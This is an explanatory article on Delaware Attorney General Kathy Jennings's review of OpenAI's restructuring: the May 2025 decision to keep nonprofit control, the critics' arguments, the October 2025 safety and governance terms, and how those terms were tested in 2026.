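# Kathy Jennings's response to OpenAI's May 2025 decision to keep nonprofit control

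## Jennings's authority over OpenAI and the plan she was reviewing

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a Delaware charity. The charity still controlled the business in 2024, when OpenAI's leaders drew up a plan to end that control. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI dropped it and announced that the charity would keep control of a restructured company. Jennings said she was encouraged and would review the new plan as well. Her response mattered because she and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, were the two state officials with clear legal standing to challenge what OpenAI did with its charity.

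Jennings is a Democrat who spent much of her career as a state prosecutor before Delaware voters first elected her attorney general in 2018. She still holds the office. She had two challengers in the September 2026 Democratic primary, during which *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reported an advertising blitz by a new political group linked to the AI industry. Jennings won anyway, by a wide margin (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). In November she won the general election with about 64 percent of the vote. *Delaware Democrats deliver big wins in statewide races* (Byrne, 2026) reported that her party kept every statewide office.

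### What a Delaware attorney general can do

An ordinary company's shareholders can sue if its directors misbehave. A charity has no owners, so in Delaware the attorney general represents its beneficiaries and holds its directors to its purpose. Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, named OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the press release that closed her review.

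OpenAI's founding documents say its charitable purpose, the aim it is legally bound to serve, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for that purpose and not for themselves. Unlike directors of a business, who owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, they must serve the mission even when doing so costs investors money.

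OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, but its founders incorporated the nonprofit in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts generally judge a corporation's governance by the law of the state that chartered it. California also has a claim to authority, since Bonta oversees charitable assets there, and some of OpenAI's critics argued that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI (2025), a letter its lawyers sent to Bonta that May, lists this among the critics' arguments.

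Jennings could demand information, which she did, object to a transaction publicly or in private negotiation, or sue. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former OpenAI employees, legal experts and nonprofit groups, said both attorneys general could sue to enforce the directors' fiduciary duty. It also quoted a legal test under which any action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is ultra vires, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. A court could stop such an action even if disinterested directors had voted for it.

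News reports often treated Jennings's approval as a legal requirement. Fortune, for example, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's plan required approval from the Delaware attorney general. Jennings has described her role more narrowly. When the review ended in October 2025, she issued a "Statement of No Objection". In announcing it, she said she had decided not to object, and cited no statute that gave her a veto.

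Going by her own wording, Jennings could object to OpenAI's plan and sue to stop it, and reports that the plan required her approval probably overstated her power. A deal that requires an official's approval cannot close until the official gives it, but a deal the official can only object to can close unless she persuades a judge to stop it. The difference was smaller in practice because OpenAI had investors waiting on the change and a deadline to meet, and even a lawsuit it won might have made it miss the deadline.

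Such a suit would not have been easy for her to win either. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, compared OpenAI's stated mission to a contract with Delaware and California, but conceded that a mission so broad could presumably cover any number of activities and structures. OpenAI could argue that a richer charity would serve humanity better than one that controlled the company. The commentary replied that courts in both states may look beyond the founding documents to what an organization's leaders have said. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that the goal was not to be the ones to build AGI but to make sure that it goes well for the world. His remark makes it harder to argue that the charity must give up control so that the company can raise enough money to build AGI.

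### The structure OpenAI wanted to leave

The founders announced in 2015 that OpenAI would do its research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory, and did not want a company answerable to shareholders to build AGI first. Donors gave the nonprofit $130.5 million, but by 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and that donations would never supply that much.

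OpenAI's nonprofit had a for-profit subsidiary. Investors could put money into the subsidiary and earn a return, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. It began as a partnership, OpenAI LP, and by 2025 the main operating company was a limited liability company, OpenAI Global, LLC. A profit cap limited what investors and employees could earn, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

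Not for Private Gain lists several further rules that limited investors' influence. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, even at the expense of their own stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Sam Altman, the chief executive, presented these arrangements as safeguards when he testified to Congress in May 2023. He said the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary and would govern AGI once it was built.

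### The December 2024 plan

In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to make the business independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI published the plan in late December. The operating company would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its stake in the business for shares in the PBC, and would hire its own staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

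OpenAI's case for this was mainly about money. Its announcement, quoted in a Reuters story in Business Standard, argued that a PBC would make it easier to "raise more capital than we'd imagined" and would leave behind "one of the best resourced non-profits in history". OpenAI also said the nonprofit's shares would gain value as the company grew, which would pay for more charity. The company was under pressure from investors, who had put in $6.6 billion that October, at a valuation of $157 billion, on a promise that OpenAI would convert within two years or let them take their money back. A later round of $40 billion had a tighter deadline. OpenAI had to complete the change by the end of 2025 to secure it, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, another Reuters story.

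*Not for Private Gain* objected to the nonprofit selling its control, arguing that no sum of money could advance the charitable purpose as much as control over one of the world's leading AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), a legal commentary, argued that a charity can lawfully abandon its purpose only under specific conditions, which probably did not exist here.

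Critics also objected that the December plan would change who could enforce OpenAI's duty to the public in court, which directly affected Jennings. Under the old structure, the people deciding how to develop and release AI models answered to the nonprofit's board, which owed its duty to the public, and an attorney general could enforce that duty. Under the December plan, those decisions would move to the PBC's board. Its directors would have to weigh the public benefit, but neither the public nor an attorney general acting for the public could sue them for weighing it badly. Only shareholders could, and most shareholders would want the directors to favor profit. Jennings would presumably have kept her authority over the nonprofit, including its use of its shares and its grants, but she would have lost her authority over the part of OpenAI that builds the technology.

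I find no weak link in the argument about control, but some of the signatories' other complaints rested on OpenAI's silence.

They listed a majority-independent board and the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival as "unknown" because the company had not commented on either. They marked the end of the profit cap as a rumor, though they cited press reports that recent investments depended on its removal.

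### The review up to May 2025

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after the first press reports but before the December announcement, and wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that month. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* published parts of the letter. If the reports were true, she wrote, "it is important that my office have an opportunity to review the terms" before any transaction closed. Her reason was that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in seeing that "charitable assets are not transferred to private interests without due consideration".

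Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, responded that any restructuring would ensure that the nonprofit continued to exist and received "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit". This addressed Jennings's point about assets, but Taylor did not promise that the nonprofit would keep control. It was also unclear at that stage whether Jennings would press the matter, since Delaware, as Axios noted, has a reputation for regulating companies and nonprofits fairly lightly.

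Jennings next acted publicly in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left it. Musk had sued in August 2024, and by November he and his fellow plaintiffs were pressing twenty-six claims in the US District Court for the Northern District of California against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. He wanted a preliminary injunction, which would freeze the conversion until trial. At the end of December, Jennings filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. In it, she told the judge that Delaware was watching and investigating the transition, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported.

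The brief may have helped OpenAI in the short run. In Deccan Herald's *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit* (2025), Reuters quoted Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, as saying that it "should definitely undercut a judge's willingness to enjoin" the deal. A judge has less reason to step in when the responsible regulator is already reviewing the deal. Musk's side replied that Delaware's interest was welcome but late, and could not protect the plaintiffs anyway, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

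Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction in March 2025 and offered a fast trial on the core claims. Her order shows why an attorney general has a stronger legal position than a donor. Several of Musk's requests failed because he lacked standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court. On his claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, the judge accepted his standing for the moment, but called it a "toss-up" whether his early emails with Altman and Brockman had created a trust at all. Some commentators took the order as a hint to the attorneys general, who, in the words of the journalist Garrison Lovely, "unquestionably have standing". *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, published under a pseudonym, argues that this reads too much into the order, because everything the judge wrote about the public interest depended on Musk first proving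 that the trust existed. That seems right about the text of the order, but Jennings would not necessarily have faced the same obstacle, since she could have relied on the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation instead of Musk's emails.

Bonta was making inquiries at the same time. The Markup (2025) reported in January that his office had asked OpenAI how it planned to transfer assets out of the nonprofit. In April he declined to join Musk's suit but continued his own investigation.

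That same month, outside groups made different demands of Bonta and Jennings. A coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups sent only Bonta the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. Their main concern was that the nonprofit should get fair market value for whatever it gave up. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to both officials. It had long argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a charity, and it wanted the nonprofit dissolved and its assets, which it put at well over $30 billion, given to the charitable sector.

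Not for Private Gain, a letter dated 17 April, focused less on the price. It asked Jennings and Bonta to demand an explanation of how the restructuring would advance the charitable purpose, and to stop the restructuring so that the nonprofit kept control. Ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates backed the letter. One of the ten, Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at the company, told The Associated Press, in a story MarketBeat carried, "I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created."

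OpenAI gave up the December plan eighteen days after the date on that letter. Jennings's office later attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

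## The 5 May 2025 announcement and Jennings's statement on it

OpenAI (2025) announced the reversal on its website on Monday 5 May, in a short post by Bret Taylor and a longer letter from Sam Altman to employees. Both men also spoke to reporters that day. Taylor set out the plan in four bullet points. Altman described the same plan but spent most of his letter arguing that OpenAI needed to restructure.

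### What OpenAI committed to

Taylor wrote that the nonprofit oversaw and controlled OpenAI and would continue to do so. Altman repeated the promise and added, "That will not change." Neither attached a condition or an end date.

The operating company, then an LLC, would become a PBC with the same mission as the nonprofit, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. Altman also wrote that OpenAI was giving up its "complex capped-profit structure" for "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". Ordinary stock puts no limit on investors' returns, and the Associated Press story *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control* (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025) listed the removal of the cap among the changes, though Altman did not write outright that returns would be unlimited. He explained that the cap had made sense when one company looked likely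 to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many companies competing.

Most of this came from the December plan. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI dials back conversion plan, nonprofit to retain control* pointed out that the earlier plan would also have made the nonprofit a big shareholder, but without control. OpenAI had changed only the term on control, which its critics cared about most.

| | Structure before May 2025 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
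|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the operating company | The nonprofit | The PBC's own board | The nonprofit |
| Legal form | LLC | PBC | PBC |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped, according to press reports | Uncapped |
| What the nonprofit gets | Profit above the cap | Shares; OpenAI gave no figure | Shares; OpenAI gave no figure |

Taylor called the new arrangement "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, largely agreed and disliked the plan for that reason. In Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025), he called it "effectively a commitment to maintain the status quo", under which, he argued, OpenAI had already failed its mission. Both descriptions are more accurate about control than about money, because removing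 the profit cap is a real change from the 2019 structure, regardless of who appoints the directors.

Altman also wrote in his letter that in OpenAI's early days, many people there thought only a few trusted people should have AI. He now wanted everyone to have it, and he described ChatGPT as one of the most direct ways he could imagine of fulfilling the mission. Meeting the demand for it, he wrote, would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions.

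This matters for the legal review because Jennings had to judge the plan against the same mission. If OpenAI fulfills its charitable purpose by supplying as much AI as possible to as many people as possible, almost any plan that raises more money serves that purpose. The argument has some merit, since a system that OpenAI can't afford to run for the public won't benefit much of humanity. But the founders wanted the purpose to restrain the business, and this interpretation would leave it with very little power to do so.

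### What OpenAI put off

Altman wrote that OpenAI would work out "the details of this plan" with the two attorneys general, Microsoft and the members of a new commission advising on the nonprofit's charitable work. The practical effect of the commitments would depend largely on those details.

The announcement did not specify the size of the nonprofit's stake. Altman promised shares "in an amount supported by independent financial advisors", and Taylor declined to give reporters a figure. PYMNTS reported that the nonprofit would be the largest shareholder, but Taylor had written only "a large shareholder", and Altman "a big shareholder".

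OpenAI also gave few details about how control would work. Taylor told reporters that the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be the nonprofit's own board members. Neither he nor Altman wrote whether the nonprofit could also remove those directors or overrule them. Not For Private Gain (2025), a follow-up letter to the attorneys general later that month, said OpenAI had published so few details that the signatories had to assume the default rules of Delaware law applied.

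Microsoft had not agreed to the plan either. It had invested or committed at least $13 billion, and Axios described its consent as the most important OpenAI still needed. Bloomberg reported that evening that the two companies were still negotiating.

OpenAI seemed more confident about its other investors. Altman told reporters that he still expected a large investment from SoftBank, the Japanese technology group. Two days later, The Decoder (2025) reported that Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion even though the nonprofit would stay in control. He conceded that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but said the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise".

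That remark undercut OpenAI's case for the December plan. If the company could raise enough money with the nonprofit in charge, it had not needed to end the nonprofit's control to pay for the mission. The attorneys general could quote Altman if OpenAI ever tried to return to that plan. Investors may have cared more about the profit cap than about who appointed the board, though, and they were getting what they wanted on the cap.

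### What Jennings said

The Associated Press's first report, which The Washington Times (2025) carried, had no reply from either attorney general. O'Brien and Beaty's later version included California's reply. Bonta's office said it was reviewing the plan, that this was "an ongoing matter" and that it was still talking to OpenAI. Bonta's office didn't give an opinion of the plan or a standard for judging it.

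Jennings went further in a statement to the technology magazine WIRED, which paraphrased her as saying she was encouraged by the announcement. The next day, Axios reprinted one sentence in her own words.

Jennings began, "Now that the company has a new plan," treating the arrangement as a new proposal. On the same day, Taylor described it as extremely close to what already existed, and if he was right, there was little to review. By treating the plan as new, Jennings kept her review open when OpenAI could have argued that dropping the December plan had ended it.

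She then said she intended to review the plan "for compliance with Delaware law", which limited her to legal questions. She would consider whether the plan was good policy for AI, or whether OpenAI was building its systems too fast, only where those questions affected the duties of a Delaware charity. A court would also be most likely to back her on legal questions.

She said she would do this "by ensuring that" the plan met two tests. "Ensuring", unlike "determining whether", suggests that she would press for changes if the plan fell short and not only inspect it, though one verb in a press statement is weak evidence. In October she did attach conditions to her statement of no objection.

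Jennings's test was whether the plan "accords with" the charitable purpose, which a plan can do simply by not conflicting with it. *Not for Private Gain* had asked her in April for a tougher test, under which OpenAI would explain how restructuring would advance the purpose. On Altman's broad reading of the mission, OpenAI would have had little trouble passing Jennings's test.

Her other test was that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". By writing "retains", Jennings took the nonprofit's existing control as the starting point. She added the word "appropriate", which Taylor and Altman had not used when they wrote of control, and did not define it. This left her free to reject an arrangement in which the nonprofit controlled the company only on paper, or to accept one in which it had less power than before.

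Jennings did not approve the plan, and she set no deadline for her review. Having no deadline probably helped her, because OpenAI had one to meet.

She also mentioned neither the profit cap nor the size of the nonprofit's stake, the two financial matters on which the nonprofit stood to lose most if it kept control. Her actions before and after the statement suggest that she cared about both. Her October 2024 letter, which Axios had published in part, was about charitable assets passing into private hands, and by the end of May 2025 she was looking for an investment bank to value OpenAI's assets, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Delaware AG Seeking Bank to Advise on OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

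She also did not mention safety by name. This looks odd because, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's October press release closing her review, Jennings had focused on three things since the beginning: putting the safety mission ahead of the PBC's financial interests, keeping the nonprofit in control, and treating the nonprofit fairly, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. In May she had spelled out only control. She may have meant "charitable purpose" to cover safety, since her office describes OpenAI's mission as including the safe development of AGI. But her office drew up the October list after she had won terms on all three points, and it probably makes her aims look more settled than they were in May.

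That November, in an interview for Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025), she said her aims were for the charity's original mission to continue and for the charity to have enough capital to fulfill it. Her emphasis had shifted again, from control in her May statement to capital, perhaps because she regarded control as already won.

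### What caused the reversal

Taylor wrote that the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders and engaging in constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general's offices. Altman called the talks "discussions". Both men wrote that the decision came after the talks, but neither wrote that the talks led to it. Jennings's office used stronger wording in October, when it wrote that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. "Prompting" implies that they urged OpenAI to act, which Taylor's account neither states nor rules out.

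Bonta claimed somewhat less in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), which quotes him as saying that his office had investigated the initial plan and then the revised one, and had "secured concessions". He listed concessions on the proper use of charitable assets, the priority of safety and a promise that OpenAI would stay in California, but did not list the nonprofit's control. In *Built to benefit everyone*, published the same day, Taylor (2025) wrote only that the nonprofit "remains in control", without mentioning that anyone had proposed otherwise.

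The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* reports that lawyers for both states argued in private talks that OpenAI's public mission had to survive the restructuring, and that Taylor acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the states. Owen Lefkon, Delaware's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks, supported by outside lawyers and financial analysts. The article isn't reliable on every point. It says Jennings and Bonta filed court papers challenging the proposed structure, but according to Law360, Jennings told the court in her brief that she was investigating, and Bonta had declined to join Musk's case.

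The order of events doesn't settle why OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Jennings wrote to OpenAI about six months before the April petitions, so they cannot explain her involvement. But OpenAI published its December plan more than two months after she opened her review, so the review alone had evidently not led the company to keep nonprofit control. Something else must have changed between December and May, either in the private talks or outside them.

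Musk's lawsuit is a possible but weak explanation for the decision. The judge had refused in March to freeze the conversion, and in the week before the announcement she dismissed some of his claims and let others proceed to a trial in 2026. No court order blocked the restructuring, although a trial held afterward could have threatened to undo it. If OpenAI hoped that keeping the nonprofit in control would make Musk give up, it was wrong, because his lawyer told Reuters that evening that the suit would continue. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the company's lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, a defense that did not depend on why the board had changed its mind.

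The April petitions had no legal force, but they gave the two officials legal arguments and former employees willing to criticize OpenAI publicly. Some signatories may be among the "civic leaders" Taylor credited, but he named nobody.

Investors had pushed OpenAI toward the December plan, but their deadline probably gave the attorneys general more leverage, since even a failed lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring and cost OpenAI tens of billions of dollars in funding. Keeping the nonprofit in control was a small concession by comparison, especially if SoftBank was willing to invest anyway. OpenAI therefore most likely gave way because two officials could sue and it could not risk the delay.

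OpenAI did not concede that it would have lost. In their letter to Bonta ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers maintained that a petition accusing the company of breaching a charitable trust lacked "both factual and legal grounding". They also complained that the petition's claims echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall. But companies often settle cases they expect to win, and one would expect lawyers to write such a letter whether or not they thought OpenAI would win.

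Delaware Public Media credits the change to discussions with both Jennings and Bonta, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed. As attorney general of the state where the nonprofit is chartered, Jennings had the more natural claim to police its governance, but Bonta says his investigation began before hers.

When Jennings told the station that she was "not shy" about filing a lawsuit, she was talking about enforcing the final terms. She has not said whether she threatened to sue in the spring of 2025, and no board minutes or correspondence from those months appear to be public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether she forced the directors to back down or persuaded a board that already had doubts.

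## What it means for the nonprofit to control the company

In May 2025 Jennings could not yet say whether OpenAI's plan gave the nonprofit "appropriate control", because OpenAI had promised control without listing the nonprofit's powers. Control can mean that the nonprofit manages the company itself, making or overruling its decisions. It can also mean that the nonprofit chooses and dismisses the company's directors but leaves the decisions to them. Or it can mean that the company's founding documents require its directors to put the nonprofit's mission first, whoever chose them.

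Under the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, the nonprofit managed the company, and the company was bound to the mission. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the operating company under a private contract called an operating agreement. In May 2025 OpenAI offered the nonprofit the power to choose directors, but it did not commit to having the nonprofit manage the company or to binding the company to the mission.

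For example, suppose a director must decide whether to release a new model. Holding it back for three months would cost the company $2 billion in sales. Some of OpenAI's safety staff think criminals could use the model to attack hospital computer systems, and others think the danger is slight.

Under the old operating agreement, the company's duties to the mission and the Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", so the director could count the $2 billion only as money that would serve the mission later. The nonprofit's board could also stop the release. If it allowed the release for the sake of sales, an attorney general could sue its members for breach of duty. A director who wanted to release the model could still have argued that doing so served the mission, since Altman interprets the mission's benefit as putting AI in many people's hands.

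### The critics' three arguments

A week after the announcement, some of the April letter's backers wrote to Jennings and Bonta again. Not For Private Gain (2025) said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction", but argued that under Delaware's default rules it would weaken the nonprofit in three ways.

A PBC's directors must by default balance the mission against other interests, the signatories wrote, so the $2 billion in the example would now count in its own right, as a loss to shareholders. Directors have the same duties whether the nonprofit or investors elect them. The nonprofit could fire directors who released the model, they wrote, but the replacements would have the same duty and face the same facts, and might feel bound to release it too.

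That last step probably goes too far. Delaware's PBC statute protects any balancing decision that is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A director who gave up $2 billion because of a serious dispute about safety would almost certainly be safe from a lawsuit, and so would a director who released the model. The weakness of the default PBC is that it allows either choice. Who the directors are therefore matters a great deal, and the nonprofit's power to pick them matters more than the letter suggests.

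The signatories also argued that electing directors is a much weaker power than managing a company. They quoted the Delaware Supreme Court, which wrote in a 2005 case that holding a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control". Shareholders can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions such as mergers, but they have no right to run the business from day to day. In the example, the nonprofit might learn of the release only afterward, when it could punish the directors but not recall the model.

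In May, it was unclear whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the PBC's directors or executives. Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI had not yet decided.

Finally, the signatories argued, as critics of the December plan had, that Jennings and Bonta would lose authority over the company's decisions, because an attorney general could not blame the nonprofit's board for failing to stop a release it had no power to stop. Large shareholders could sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, but the signatories knew of no reported case of this since Delaware passed its PBC law more than a decade earlier.

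An attorney general could act indirectly, because the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in the PBC. If the nonprofit had grounds to sue the PBC's directors and refused, she could ask whether its own directors were neglecting their duty. This would be slow, and Taylor had said that the two boards would probably have the same members at first, in which case the nonprofit's directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

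The signatories asked for changes that Delaware law already allowed. They wanted OpenAI to write a primary duty to the mission into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company and sets its basic rules. They also wanted that duty to be enforceable. This could be done through a contract giving the nonprofit at least the powers it had under the LLC agreement, including the power to fire directors and executives, or through another form of outside enforcement as strong as the attorneys general's.

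### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta on 15 May, three days after the date of the critics' letter. OpenAI's position was that the nonprofit would control the PBC through its right to appoint and remove directors. This settled Bloomberg's question about firing them, and it is what most business lawyers would mean by control of a corporation. A parent company usually controls a subsidiary this way, and directors tend to pay attention to whoever can remove them.

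A parent company and its subsidiary usually have the same goal, which is profit. OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to have a different goal, at least some of the time. Appointing the company's directors does not change what those directors must weigh, and OpenAI had answered its critics only about removing directors, not about the directors' duties.

Robert Weissman's complaint that OpenAI had already failed its mission under the old structure raises a different doubt. The nonprofit then had every power the critics wanted to keep, so those powers may not be enough to hold the company to its mission. The events of November 2023 give that doubt some support. The nonprofit's board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was chief executive again and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board lost because the company's employees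 and investors could do more damage to it than it could do to them, not because a contract term stopped it.

This is a good reason not to expect too much from legal control, but it doesn't justify giving that control up. A board with weak legal powers would have been in a worse position in 2023, and an attorney general can't enforce powers the nonprofit doesn't have.

### The terms Jennings obtained

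On 5 September 2025, after reports of deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots, Jennings and Bonta sent OpenAI a joint letter about safety. They wrote that the existing safeguards had not worked and asked for information about OpenAI's safety precautions and how it governed them. Their review of the restructuring had begun with charitable assets, but it now included product safety failures as well, because they considered deploying AI safely part of OpenAI's charitable mission.

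The statement of no objection followed on 28 October. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the conditions gave the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. This was close to what OpenAI had offered in May, but the conditions on safety went well beyond that offer.

On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee, a group of its directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the PBC's, but may attend all PBC board and committee meetings. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University,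 remained chair.

Staff disagree about whether the model is safe, so the decision is about safety, and the director in the example may now consider only what the mission requires, not the $2 billion. If the PBC's board decides to release the model anyway, the committee can stop it. If the committee fails to act because it is worried about sales, Jennings can challenge its members as directors of a charity.

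| | Old LLC agreement | Default PBC | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What directors weigh on safety | The mission first | Mission, shareholders and others affected | The mission only |
| What they weigh on other matters | The mission first | Mission, shareholders and others affected | Mission, shareholders and others affected |
| Who can stop a release | The nonprofit's board | The PBC's board | The PBC's board or the nonprofit's safety committee |
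| What an attorney general can police | The nonprofit's management of the whole company | The nonprofit's use of its votes | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the agreed terms |

Much depends on what counts as a safety issue. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (November 2025), the attorneys general defined the term to include everything the committee's members do and decide in that role. The committee can therefore bring a disputed release under the strict rule by taking it up. The definition helps less with decisions that affect safety indirectly, such as how much computing power safety researchers get or how soon the next model is due. OpenAI could plausibly call those business decisions, and its directors could then weigh profit again.

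Jennings and Bonta also gained new ways to monitor the company through their memoranda of understanding, the written agreements behind the conditions. The memoranda contain twenty requirements. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet with the two offices at least every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the nonprofit's rights over the PBC, and pay for experts to help them assess it.

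### What the critics thought the nonprofit kept and lost

Not For Private Gain judged the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, though "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". Its backers got some of what they had asked for in May: the nonprofit's power to fire the PBC's directors and, for safety decisions only, a primary duty to the mission. They gave lobbying as an example of a subject where the company's commercial interests might conflict with the mission and the directors could still weigh both.

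The nonprofit lost its general power to manage the company and its right to govern AGI. OpenAI had earlier reserved AGI for the nonprofit and excluded it from Microsoft's license, so that the nonprofit could decide not to sell it at all. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI. The nonprofit can now influence what happens to AGI only through its choice of directors and its safety committee.

The nonprofit's power over directors is also limited. Only the nonprofit can appoint them, but shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The critics worried that investors could use this power against directors they thought took the mission too seriously. The danger looks small for now because the nonprofit held 26 percent of the shares in October 2025. If it voted against a removal, investors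 would need about nine-tenths of the remaining votes. That protection will shrink if OpenAI issues new shares to others.

The critics were more worried about who sat on the two boards, and their case on this point is stronger. In November 2025 every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. As nonprofit directors, they are supposed to supervise the PBC and remove any of its directors who neglect the mission, which would mean removing themselves. Jennings and Bonta required those on both boards to attend yearly training on their duties, which may help a conscientious director notice a conflict but does not eliminate it.

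The safety committee has a milder version of the same problem, since only its chair has to stay off the PBC's board. Its powers must match how it operated before the recapitalization. An unpublished OpenAI document from September 2024 apparently describes that practice, so outsiders can't check whether the committee is using all its authority.

Jennings and Bonta required the PBC to use the Charter as its guide to carrying out the mission, which saved the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the certificate does not legally bind the company to it. OpenAI seems unlikely to honor the promise voluntarily now that it has so many strong rivals, but Jennings can at least ask about it at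 her meetings.

The October terms gave "appropriate control" a fairly definite meaning. The nonprofit got a veto on safety and a say over who runs everything else, which is much more than a default PBC would have given it. Jennings accepted these terms even though they left the nonprofit with clearly less control than it had in May, when she said it should retain control.

### Tests of the terms in 2026

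Jennings had given OpenAI a year, until 28 October 2026, to have at least two people on the nonprofit's board, including Kolter, who were not also on the PBC's board. On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and its safety committee. Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to tell whether an AI model might endanger people. If he stays off the PBC's board, he and Kolter meet the condition.

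Christiano is also an unusually independent choice. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A company that wanted a director to approve whatever it proposed would not have picked him. But two directors can't outvote the rest of the board, and his influence will depend on whether the safety committee's other members agree with him.

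That committee was already under pressure. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) wrote that the committee had the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. But Kolter had not commented publicly on a recent series of safety incidents, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

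Later that month, OpenAI chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The October terms were meant to produce this result, but it is weak evidence that they did, because a company under that much scrutiny had good commercial reasons to be careful and might have held the model back under any structure.

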